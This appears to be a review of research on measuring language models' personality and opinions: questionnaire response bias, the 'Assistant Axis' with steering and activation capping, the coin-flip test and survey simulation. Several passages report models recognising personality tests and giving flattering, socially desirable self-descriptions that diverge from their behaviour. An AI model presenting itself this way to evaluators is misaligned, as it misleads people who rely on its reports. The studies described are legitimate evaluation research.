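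These shares describe differences between models. If all 56 had exactly the same temperament, bias would account for 100 percent of the variation, however distinct that temperament was. The result undermines claims that one model is more neurotic than another, but it does not rule out a shared character. The models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale, which counts against a shared flattering profile. The choice of models may be part of the reason. Forty-six of the 56 were open-weight models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, many of them small, and five models gave the same number in answer to every item. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, showed about half as much bias as the open-weight ones across the personality and risk tests, though still more than the average person.

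Meyer's group examined 29 scales and tasks covering personality and attitudes to risk, and found that models' consistency came almost entirely from tests whose items were all scored in the same direction. The more evenly a test balanced items scored in opposite directions, the less consistent the models' answers were. Across the 29 tests, this correlation was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. The result weakens a common defence of these questionnaires, which is that models answer their items consistently.

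Repeating a questionnaire cannot separate a model's personality from its response bias, because the bias is itself stable. The review *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* concludes that models have reproducible profiles that differ from one another. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also finds coherent and relatively stable profiles, but acknowledges that it has no external check on behaviour. Stable response bias could produce both results.

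Socially desirable answers look the same as those of a model with a good character, so detecting them takes a different kind of evidence. One approach is to vary how obvious the test is. Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* reports an experiment in which models such as GPT-4 could recognize a personality test and gave more flattering answers when given several questions at once. A fixed trait should not depend on the number of questions. Another approach, used in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), is to have models choose between statements matched for desirability, so that desirability no longer decides the answer.

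### Whether five dimensions describe a model

Big Five scores are useful for people partly because the dimensions are fairly separate, so a person's conscientiousness is a poor guide to how outgoing they are. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested whether the dimensions are also separate in 244 models from 49 families. They first checked whether the questionnaire items made sense for a language model. Items written for people did not meet their standard, but items adapted for models could, and they used the best of five candidate inventories.

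Four of the five dimensions had correlations of at least 0.92 with one another, so a model's score on one nearly determines its scores on the other three, and the test does not measure five separate traits. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores. Zierahn's group concludes that the inventory fails to capture meaningful differences between models, and it does fail as a way to rank models by personality. But models with nearly the same character would also get nearly the same scores, so the 3 percent figure could mean either that the inventory is insensitive or that the models are alike.

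### Self-description and behaviour

A questionnaire score would be good evidence of a character if it predicted how the model behaves elsewhere. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models with personality questionnaires and with tasks drawn from psychology. They report that post-training made the models' self-descriptions more stable and more socially desirable. The self-descriptions rarely predicted behaviour in the tasks, and when they did, it was often in the opposite direction from what human psychology would suggest. Prompts that assigned a personality changed the models' self-descriptions much more than their behaviour.

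Psychological tasks don't closely resemble ordinary use. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared questionnaires with responses to 104 real queries, including requests for advice and opinions. Each query had five possible responses. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how close each response was to their own thinking and had filled in personality and values questionnaires. A response counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people tended to identify with it. Song's group then calculated the probability of each response under eight open-weight models, and ranked the five traits for each model by the average probability of the matching responses.

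Two questionnaires of different lengths mostly agreed on a model's ranking of the five traits, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The average correlation between the longer questionnaire and the response probabilities was 0.26. A ranking of five traits is a coarse measure, and the results for single models ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. However, a parallel comparison on ten basic values, such as security and achievement, showed a similar gap (0.74 against 0.31). The responses were related to what the questionnaires measure, because people's questionnaire profiles predicted which responses they identified with.

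The method has its own weakness because it scores responses that the model did not write. But when Song and colleagues mixed the five responses with ten that the model had written, the highest-ranked of the five had a median rank of fourth out of 15, so at least one response per query was usually plausible for the model.

Song's group also attributes the agreement between questionnaires to items whose wording gives away the trait. A model can then recognise what a question is about and give the approved answer. When the researchers rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, the models' answers to items about the same trait became less consistent.

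Questionnaires written for humans may cover the wrong topics for assistants. Many items presuppose a body or a social life, so a model has no good answer to a statement about enjoying parties, for example. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things that assistants do, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. Their answers formed five consistent dimensions, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

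Each of the 25 models also answered 20 ordinary prompts five times. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these answers on the five dimensions, and three language models rated all 2,500. The people and the model judges agreed moderately well about how the 25 models differ, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the people's ratings at 0.09 on average. Noise in the people's ratings can't explain this low correlation, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

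Guardedness shows the mismatch between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings most clearly, because people rated it most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Across all 25 models, the correlation between self-described and rated guardedness was −0.14. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the confidence interval includes zero. Self-described verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

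In a secondary result, Contreras found that the models' self-descriptions on responsiveness, a trait close to being a good assistant in general, agreed much better with the model judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). The difference is only just significant and comes from a single uncorrected test. If it holds up, it matters for any study that uses a language model as judge, including the trait rankings, because the judge could confirm an assistant's flattering account of itself when human readers would not.

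### The case for valid scores

The main defence of personality tests for models comes from Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues at Cambridge and Google DeepMind. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) reports that they tested 18 models. According to Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, they used structured prompts to give the models two inventories, one with 300 questions and one much shorter. They then checked whether, for example, a model's extraversion score on one inventory correlated more strongly with its extraversion score on the other than with its scores for other traits, and whether the scores were related to behaviour in other tasks. Larger post-trained models gave reliable and valid scores under this procedure, but smaller models and base models did not. St John's College,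 Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* adds that when the researchers used prompts to change a model's personality, the change also affected tasks such as writing social media posts.

This result conflicts less with the critics' findings than it seems to, because the two sides compare different things. Meyer's group treats each model, in its default state, as one respondent and asks how models differ. Serapio-García's group varied the prompt, which included short descriptions of a person, and found that a single model's scores on different tests rose and fell together. This is good evidence that a large post-trained model can play a described character consistently across two questionnaires and a piece of writing. It is much weaker evidence about the character the assistant has when nobody describes one.

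The conflict with *The Personality Illusion* over behaviour is harder to resolve, since both groups assigned personalities by prompt. The choice of task may matter, because a social media post lets a model sound extraverted, while the psychological tasks required it to act in a way that nobody had described. Serapio-García himself cautions that a chatbot can claim to be agreeable and still behave disagreeably.

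### A shared way of presenting oneself

When assistants from different developers all describe themselves as conscientious, kind and calm, the agreement is evidence that they present themselves in a similar way, whether or not they behave that way. Post-training appears to strengthen this pattern. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuning systematically shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. As a possible mechanism, Contreras suggests that post-training shapes what a model writes about itself without forcing its other behaviour to match.

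Assistants do not all present themselves the same way, however. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to coping with stress, and looked for patterns in how the models' scores differed. A single component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance. Models at one end more readily endorsed statements about feelings, bodily sensations and an inner life, while those at the other end favoured socially desirable statements. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, their answers converged mainly on the items that had separated them along this component. Much of the apparent difference between assistants in empathy or anxiety may therefore reflect how readily they talk about themselves as if they were people.

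Developers do not seem to set this uniformly across their models. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 13 points apart. The interpretation of the component is also incomplete, since six human-rated properties of the items explained only 22 percent of the variation in how strongly items were tied to it. Keying direction was not among the six, so response bias may account for some of the rest.

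Opinion surveys can have the same problems, because they also use fixed answer scales. If agreement always counted as the liberal answer, a model that tends to agree with everything would appear liberal.

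## Where the assistant's character sits in a model and how far it reaches

Trait choices and questionnaires depend on what an assistant writes. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can also examine what the network computes before it writes anything. At every layer and for every token, the network produces a list of several thousand numbers called its activations. If these differ consistently when the same model answers as its usual assistant and as a pirate, researchers can use the difference to locate the character inside the network.

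### From 275 roles to one main direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for where the assistant's character sits in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to jester, ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model then marked whether the model had taken on the role fully in each answer, taken it on while still identifying as an AI, or ignored it.

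The researchers kept the answers in which the model took on the role and averaged their activations at a middle layer. Each role became one point in a space with thousands of dimensions, or two points if the model sometimes played it fully and sometimes only in part. Each model had between 377 and 463 points.

Principal component analysis simplifies such a cloud of points. It subtracts the average of all the points and finds the direction along which they spread out most, which is the first component. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles. The first one separates much the same roles in all three models:

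| Model | Roles near one end | Roles near the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | bohemian, trickster, bard | engineer, analyst, researcher |
| Qwen 3 32B | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | evaluator, examiner, reviewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ghost, hermit, wraith | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

The researchers also recorded each model answering the questions without a role. On the first component, this default assistant was only 3 percent of the way from the professional end to the opposite end. On the next nine components, it was much nearer the middle.

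The list of roles influences this result. All three models played the same roles, and a list with fewer roles like "ghost" and more like "accountant" might have a different main direction. But the method doesn't force the default assistant to one end of that direction, because the researchers calculated the components from the role-playing answers alone.

They then defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

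Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average activation of the fully played roles

A model's position on the axis is how far its activations extend along it. The axis points roughly the same way as the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

Assistants that share an axis can still differ in their traits. When Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles, the traits closest to Gemma's assistant included "calm" and "methodical", those closest to Qwen's included "pensive" and "educational", and those closest to Llama's included "strategic" and "patient". "Poetic" was among the traits least like Gemma's assistant, which is consistent with the trait's low rank in GPT-5.1's trait choices.

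### Pushing a model along the axis

Lu's group used steering to test whether the axis tracks more than writing style, since a bard's answers contain more verse than a consultant's. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. When a prompt told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When it was steered away from the assistant, it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, so the axis reflects some style as well as identity.

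The researchers also took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Base models have no assistant character to strengthen, so the researchers gave them openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" and collected 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength. When the models were steered towards the assistant end, more of the speakers in the continuations were supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer had a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves as friendlier and more helpful. In Gemma they became less outgoing and less anxious, and in Llama they became less creative and less curious.

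This is good evidence that the direction had a meaning before post-training, as the persona selection model would predict. The base version of Gemma has nearly the same principal components, but this is weaker evidence because the base model was reading answers that the post-trained version had written. It shows that the base model can tell those characters apart, but not that it would write them the same way.

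### Which conversations move a model away

A model's position can change during a conversation even without a role prompt. Lu's group had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with each assistant. The conversations covered four areas, with 100 in each. The assistants stayed in their usual range during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

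From the content of a user's message alone, the researchers could predict 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the position of the next answer, but only about 10 percent of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous answer. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures, questions about the model's inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. If survey questions have the same effect, questions about loneliness and tax in the same questionnaire could be answered by somewhat different versions of the assistant.

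Coding may keep a model in character only for a while. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed models through long coding sessions, including one of 9,643 steps. It found substantial drift in 17 of 23 leading models from ten organisations, mainly in behaviour that depends on the model's identity and tone. Compressing the conversation history did not reliably undo the drift, but adding a single anchor to the context largely restored the models' usual manner.

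The axis also varies between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted it from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.911 with the Spanish one, 0.621 with the Chinese one and 0.378 with the Swahili one. Two separate extractions in the same language had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so noise explains little of the Swahili result. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less like the English one. A language model translated all the prompts and no human checked them, so some of the gap may come from translation. These differences may be one reason an assistant's questionnaire scores change with the language of the test.

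### Activation capping and its cost

Steering changes every answer, including those that were already in character. Lu and colleagues also developed a gentler method, activation capping, which sets a floor on the model's position and intervenes only when the position falls below it:

new activation = activation + max(floor − position, 0) × axis

Here the axis has length 1. With a floor of 10, an activation at position 7 moves up by 3, and one at position 12 doesn't move. The researchers set the floor at about the default assistant's average position and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

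Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 test prompts designed to draw them out, according to the paper. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent in its plain-language summary. Scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and some settings raised them slightly.

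The method probably harms performance slightly more than these results show, because the researchers used the same benchmarks to choose the best of many settings. None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where holding a model to one character seems most likely to hurt performance. It could also hurt survey simulation, which requires a model to answer as other people. The floor also has to suit the language. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's ordinary state lay below the English floor in all 30 other languages, so a cap set at that floor would alter even its normal answers in those languages.

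### What the axis shows about opinions

*The Assistant Axis* does not measure opinions. Some of its 240 questions invite an opinion, but the judge scored only how well the model played its role. A character's position on the axis is also a poor guide to its values. In Qwen, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gave harmful answers more often. A socialist and a libertarian could likewise be equally far from the assistant and disagree about almost everything.

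In ordinary chat answers, the role components explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations. The rest presumably reflects the content and grammar of the answer, and could well include a model's view on gun laws.

*Social Priors* (2026) reports on four versions of Qwen3-32B trained to hold different social beliefs, one of them antisocial. All four had moved away from the original model along the Assistant Axis, the antisocial one furthest. Capping, which holds a model near the assistant end of that axis, did not change how strongly they endorsed the beliefs they had learned. Capping therefore does not restore a model's earlier opinions, at least when training has changed them.

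### A fair coin in the user's message

The axis shows which character is answering, but not whether that character also affects text that someone else is supposed to be writing. The coin-flip test, which Marks and colleagues first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks for this effect. A user describes a harmless task and a harmful one, and explains that a coin flip will decide which one the assistant should do. The user then announces the flip, and the message ends just before the result. The next word is part of the user's message and the coin is fair, so a neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal probability.

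In one example where heads meant the harmless task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. It favoured the harmless result across the 50 versions of the test, while its base model typically stayed near 50 percent.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Nguyen paired each of 10 harmless tasks with each of 10 harmful ones and wrote every pair in four ways, varying which task came first and which result led to the harmless task. This gives 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 items. The score is an average over all of them:

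bias = average of (probability of the harmless result − probability of the harmful result)

The probabilities of heads and tails are first rescaled to sum to 1. Averaging the four versions cancels preferences that have nothing to do with harm. For example, a model that always gives heads 70 percent scores 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 when heads leads to the harmless task and −0.40 when tails does, for an average of 0. A preference for the task described first cancels in the same way.

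Half the bias plus 0.5 gives the probability an assistant put on the harmless result. Qwen 2.5 14B had a bias of 0.662, so it put 0.5 + 0.331, or 83 percent, on the harmless result. For the last column of the table, Nguyen separately asked each assistant which task in a pair it would prefer, and correlated the strength of that preference with the coin-flip bias over the 100 pairs.

| Post-trained model | Bias | Probability of the harmless result | Correlation with the assistant's own preference |
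|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.078 | 54% | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.235 | 62% | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.662 | 83% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.584 | 79% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.257 | 63% | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.577 | 79% | 0.47 |

Base models showed almost no bias at any size, apart from a mild one in the largest Qwen. In the post-trained models, the bias generally grew with size, though not from Qwen 14B to 32B. Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly towards the harmful result, which Nguyen could not explain. The bias also appeared in text without chat formatting, so the special markers around a user's turn don't cause it.

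For Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias was about 0.10 in the base model, changed little during supervised fine-tuning, and rose to about 0.40 at the DPO stage. Olmo 3 32B Think went through the same sequence of stages, but its bias stayed near the base value throughout. The preference data may explain the difference. Instruct was trained on rankings of chat responses, while Think was trained on rankings that placed a strong reasoner's output above a weak one's on reasoning tasks. DPO seems to produce the bias only when the preferences concern how an assistant should behave, although the two versions also differ in other parts of their training.

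### Two readings of the bias

Nguyen gives two explanations. The first is that the network is still a neutral predictor of text, but the assistant's character now affects how the network represents other speakers, including the user. Marks and colleagues call this persona leakage. The second is that training has changed the predictor itself, so the whole network is biased towards harmless outcomes and the character can no longer be separated from it.

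The bias depends on the assistant's character. Nguyen tested versions of the Llama and Qwen models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give harmful advice. The users in the training data made ordinary requests, and the models were trained only on the assistant's replies. The bias fell from 0.078 to as low as −0.17 in Llama 3.1 8B, and to a fraction of its earlier value in Qwen 2.5 14B. There would be no reason to expect these drops if the bias came only from what the models had learned about users.

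*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in its activations that predicted which tasks the assistant favoured. The same direction predicted an evil persona's choices, with a correlation of 0.24, although that persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. The direction therefore seems to encode the preferences of whichever character is active. The study found no clear sign that a single set of preferences influences every persona. These results fit the first reading somewhat better, since the coin-flip bias could arise because the assistant remains the active character while the network continues the user's message.

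*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) lends some support to the second reading. It found that post-trained models recognise text they have generated and make more confident predictions when continuing it. This would not be expected of a model that only predicts other people's text. But recognising its own text does not show that a model has preferences about outcomes, and Nguyen concludes that the coin-flip results fit both readings. A possible test would be to train models towards several distinct characters, as Maiya's group did, and see whether the bias in the user's turn varies with the character.

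The coin-flip bias could have a simpler explanation. Marks and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids continuing extremely harmful text even when there is no dialogue, and the bias could be a mild form of the same avoidance. The correlation with the assistant's stated preferences doesn't rule this out, because both measures would rise with how harmful a task sounds. Neither study offered a choice between two harmless tasks or two political positions. Harm avoidance is probably among the preferences that developers train hardest, so an assistant's political leanings may influence the user's turn less.

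### Assistants that play users

Simulating users is a broader test, because the model has to write whole messages as someone else. Developers often have one model play the user to evaluate another. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) showed that assistants do this badly, writing messages that are too clear, too cooperative and too alike, and that better assistants make worse simulated users. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model for the role, using the users' side of real ChatGPT conversations. When it replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, the success rate of the GPT-4o assistant under test fell from 74.6 to 57.4 percent.

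Starting this training from a base model worked better than starting from an assistant. Before the training, however, the Llama base models predicted real users' messages less well than the assistants did. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found the opposite order when it compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B on a writing task. The base version scored 0.554 and the post-trained version 0.597, where lower means closer to real users. The paper treats this result as preliminary because it covers only one model and one task.

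In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) define "assistant bias" as a model's tendency to stay helpful and goal-directed while playing a user, and look for its cause in the model's activations. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They then subtracted the average activation for the assistant's view from the average for the user's view, which cancels most of what the two have in common, such as the topic. The result, the user role vector, points weakly away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits they checked, including "cooperative" and "accommodating".

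Steering along this vector changed how the model wrote. With no instruction to act as a user, its requests rose from 1.51 to 3.76 on a five-point scale of how user-like they were. The gain was much smaller when the model had to play a struggling student in a mathematics tutoring session. Similarity to real students, also out of five, rose only from 2.61 to 2.73. All of that came from writing style, while similarity in how the students worked through problems stayed at 3.13. The behaviour of the simulated students shows why:

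| Share of student messages showing | Real students | Model without steering | Model with strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistakes | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarification questions | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering brought misunderstandings close to the real rate, but it made doubt and mistakes far too common and hardly affected the excess of questions. The strongest steering also reproduced individual students less well, lowering the similarity score from 3.49 to 3.20 when the prompt described how a particular student writes. This would be a serious drawback in survey work, where researchers want to reproduce the differences between respondents.

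Jeong and colleagues tested mainly one small model and used other models as judges. Their results and those of Naous and colleagues also weaken the evidence from the Assistant Axis drift experiment, in which AI assistants played all the users. People checked whether those transcripts sounded natural, but real users may well cause different amounts of drift.

### Asking outside the assistant's turn

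The coin-flip test and the simulated users both show that the assistant's character can remain when the question is moved outside the assistant's turn. A researcher who has the model complete a respondent's message instead of answering a question may therefore not avoid that character.

Another approach is to drop the chat template, the markers that show whose turn it is. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, did this with eight assistants of up to 9 billion parameters and asked them about themselves. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" fell from 53 to 36 percent of answers, still above the 12 percent in the base models. Claims to have feelings or experiences rose from 1 to 15 percent, above the base models' 5.5 percent. Without the template, these models answered differently from both the usual assistants and the base models. Removing the template may still make answers more varied.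 *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) removed it from fourteen models and found a wider range of metaphors for time than the usual rivers and weavers.

Much of the assistant also remains when a model is assigned a different character. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, to compare speakers in Gemma 3 4B. The model answered emotional messages as itself or as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for every speaker. When the model instead wrote a story about a character, nearly all the features tied to the assistant's traits and identity were active in about 2 percent of samples or fewer. The main results also held in Llama 3.1 8B.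 The study did not ask any of these speakers for an opinion, so whether a character in a story would answer a survey with less of the assistant's slant remains untested.

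## Base models and assistants answering the same opinion survey

A base model has no default character, so giving the same survey to a base model and the assistant trained from it is a direct way to see what post-training does to measured opinions. Seth Grief-Albert and three colleagues did this with three such pairs in *Emulate or Estimate?*. They argue that earlier studies of how well language models can stand in for survey respondents disagreed partly because they set the models two different tasks. In emulation, the model answers as one individual at a time and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model gives the percentage of a group that would choose each option. The base models were better at emulation, and the assistants were mostly better at estimation.

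### Fifty-nine questions about the economy

The questions came from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality, and each had four options. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of the American public and of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, people with high incomes, and Protestants.

For emulation, every model answered each question 100 times in its own words without seeing the options, and a judge model matched the answers to the options. The base models continued the transcript of an interview in which the participant had already mentioned an attribute, such as being a Democrat. The researchers told the assistants to answer as a person with that attribute. For estimation, the assistants wrote out percentages, while the base models completed an unfinished list of percentages several times and the researchers averaged the results.

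The table gives each model's average distance from the people's answers across the seven conditions (the whole public and the six groups). Lower is better.

| Model | Emulation: total variation | Emulation: Wasserstein | Estimation: total variation | Estimation: Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, assistant | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
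| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, assistant | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, assistant | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Equal share for every option | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

In emulation, the base model had lower errors than its assistant in all three pairs and all seven conditions, by both distance measures. By total variation, all three assistants did worse than simply assigning every option an equal share. In estimation, the assistants did better than their base models in the two larger pairs. The two 7B models nearly tied, and neither did better than equal shares. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the lowest errors of all (0.142 and 0.267).

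Someone who needs only percentages would therefore do better to ask a large assistant for them. The 32B assistant's stated percentages (0.347) were closer to the people's answers than its base model's interviews were (0.443). The base model's advantage matters when someone needs individual answers, as in simulated interviews or focus groups.

The different prompts weaken the comparison, because the interview format may itself encourage more natural answers. Sampling settings are unlikely to explain the gap. Even when the researchers ran the assistants at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more likely, the overlap in two-word phrases between an assistant's answers was 8 to 14 times as high as between its base model's. The judge also adds some error, since it agreed with a member of the research team on 74 percent of 200 answers. But the base models also did better in a separate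 check that used first-token probabilities instead of a judge, at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

### Group differences that shrink or double

A simulated population should also reproduce how much groups differ from one another. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the answers of every pair of the six groups, both in the Pew data and in each model. The distances in the base models were about 70 percent of the human distances on average, while those in the assistants were 2.0 to 2.2 times the human distances. The base models also ranked the pairs by distance more accurately, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the assistants, although the two 32B models scored nearly the same.

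The base models may shrink group differences more than the 70 percent suggests, because sampling noise adds to the measured distances. Each simulated group gave only about 80 to 90 usable answers per question, and chance alone typically makes two samples of that size from the same evenly divided population differ by about 0.1.

The researchers read the doubling as a sign of stereotyping, but a model can exaggerate group differences without stereotyping if its answers vary too little within each group. Suppose 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another support a tax, so the distance between the groups is 0.10. A model that always gives each group's most common answer makes the first group unanimously in favour and the second unanimously against, which raises the distance to 1. If both groups leaned the same way, the same model would make them identical.

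The distinction between the two tasks also helps explain results that seem to show the opposite. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) scored 45 models on how well they predicted human answers in 20 datasets, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. A score of 0 is no better than predicting equal shares for every answer, and 100 is a perfect match. The best assistant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 and the best base model 15.9. However, they read the base models' answers from token probabilities and had the assistants state percentages, so the comparison is largely between emulation and estimation. They also found that instruction tuning raised scores on questions where most people agree and lowered them on questions that divide people. They attribute this to two opposing effects, better instruction following and less varied output.

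### One character or a general loss of variety

*Emulate or Estimate?* uses the persona selection model to explain why assistants emulate respondents badly. A base model can continue an interview as any of the people it has learned to write as, but an assistant is one character who has to play every respondent, which limits how much of the population's variety its answers can show. The same character would also explain why assistants estimate public opinion well, because a helpful assistant answers factual questions with the best information it has.

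The paper also gives a simpler explanation, that post-training may reduce the variety of everything a model writes, with no character involved. Assistants have lost variety even on tasks without a respondent to imitate, which supports this explanation. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that post-trained models favour 7 when asked to pick a random number, and become almost fully predictable in some states of simple games such as rock-paper-scissors. Fewer mistakes explain only part of the variety that the Olmo 3 models lost. On a test of following precise instructions, Karouzos and colleagues found that 83 percent of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers.

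These results do not refute the bottleneck explanation, since the assistant still picks the number or solves the problem. The cases in which post-training helps do not refute it either. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on more than 10,000 human decisions in games. In bargaining, negotiation and other games with several rounds, the base models predicted people's choices better by nearly 10 to 1. The post-trained models did better on one-shot textbook games, and even in the opening round of the longer games. A sensible character standing in for every player would miss the retaliation and reciprocity that build up over several rounds. But narrow predictions, whatever their cause, would also do best where people mostly behave alike.

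### Simulated respondents from twelve countries

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Tulu 3 through its training. Tulu 3 is an openly documented assistant built on the Llama 3.1 70B base model. Ziaei took 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey and wrote a profile of about 60 words for each respondent, covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and broad values. The model answered each question as that person would, using a single number. The six test questions covered subjects such as confidence in the government and whether men make better political leaders.

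Ziaei measured spread as the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by the standard deviation of people's answers, averaged over countries and questions. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do.

| Training stage | Exact matches with the respondent | Spread, all countries | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
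| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference optimisation | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-optimised model, further trained on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed half of the spread, and later stages restored little of it. Some of the lost spread was error, because the base model's answers varied more than people's and were less accurate on average (off by 1.12 scale points, against 0.93 after fine-tuning). The base model's results were similar for the two sets of countries, and the gap between them appeared during supervised fine-tuning. Most other assistants in the study also showed a gap, but Qwen 3.5 9B showed hardly any, so post-training does not always produce one.

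These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the rival explanation, that post-training only made the probabilities more extreme. Ziaei had each model give its single most probable answer. More extreme probabilities would not have changed that answer, so the spread of answers would have stayed the same. But the post-trained model more often gave the same top answer for people with different profiles. The base model got a differently worded prompt, which may account for part of the change.

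The lowest figures come from the last row of the table, where Ziaei trained the assistant further on other questions from the survey. That version had the most exact matches, but for Nigeria it kept only 11 percent of the human spread. A low ratio is partly a product of the method, because people with the same profile disagree, and even the best single guess for each profile would keep only about 31 percent of the spread on average. The model stayed well above that level for the Western countries but fell below it for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, where its answers missed differences that the profiles could have predicted.

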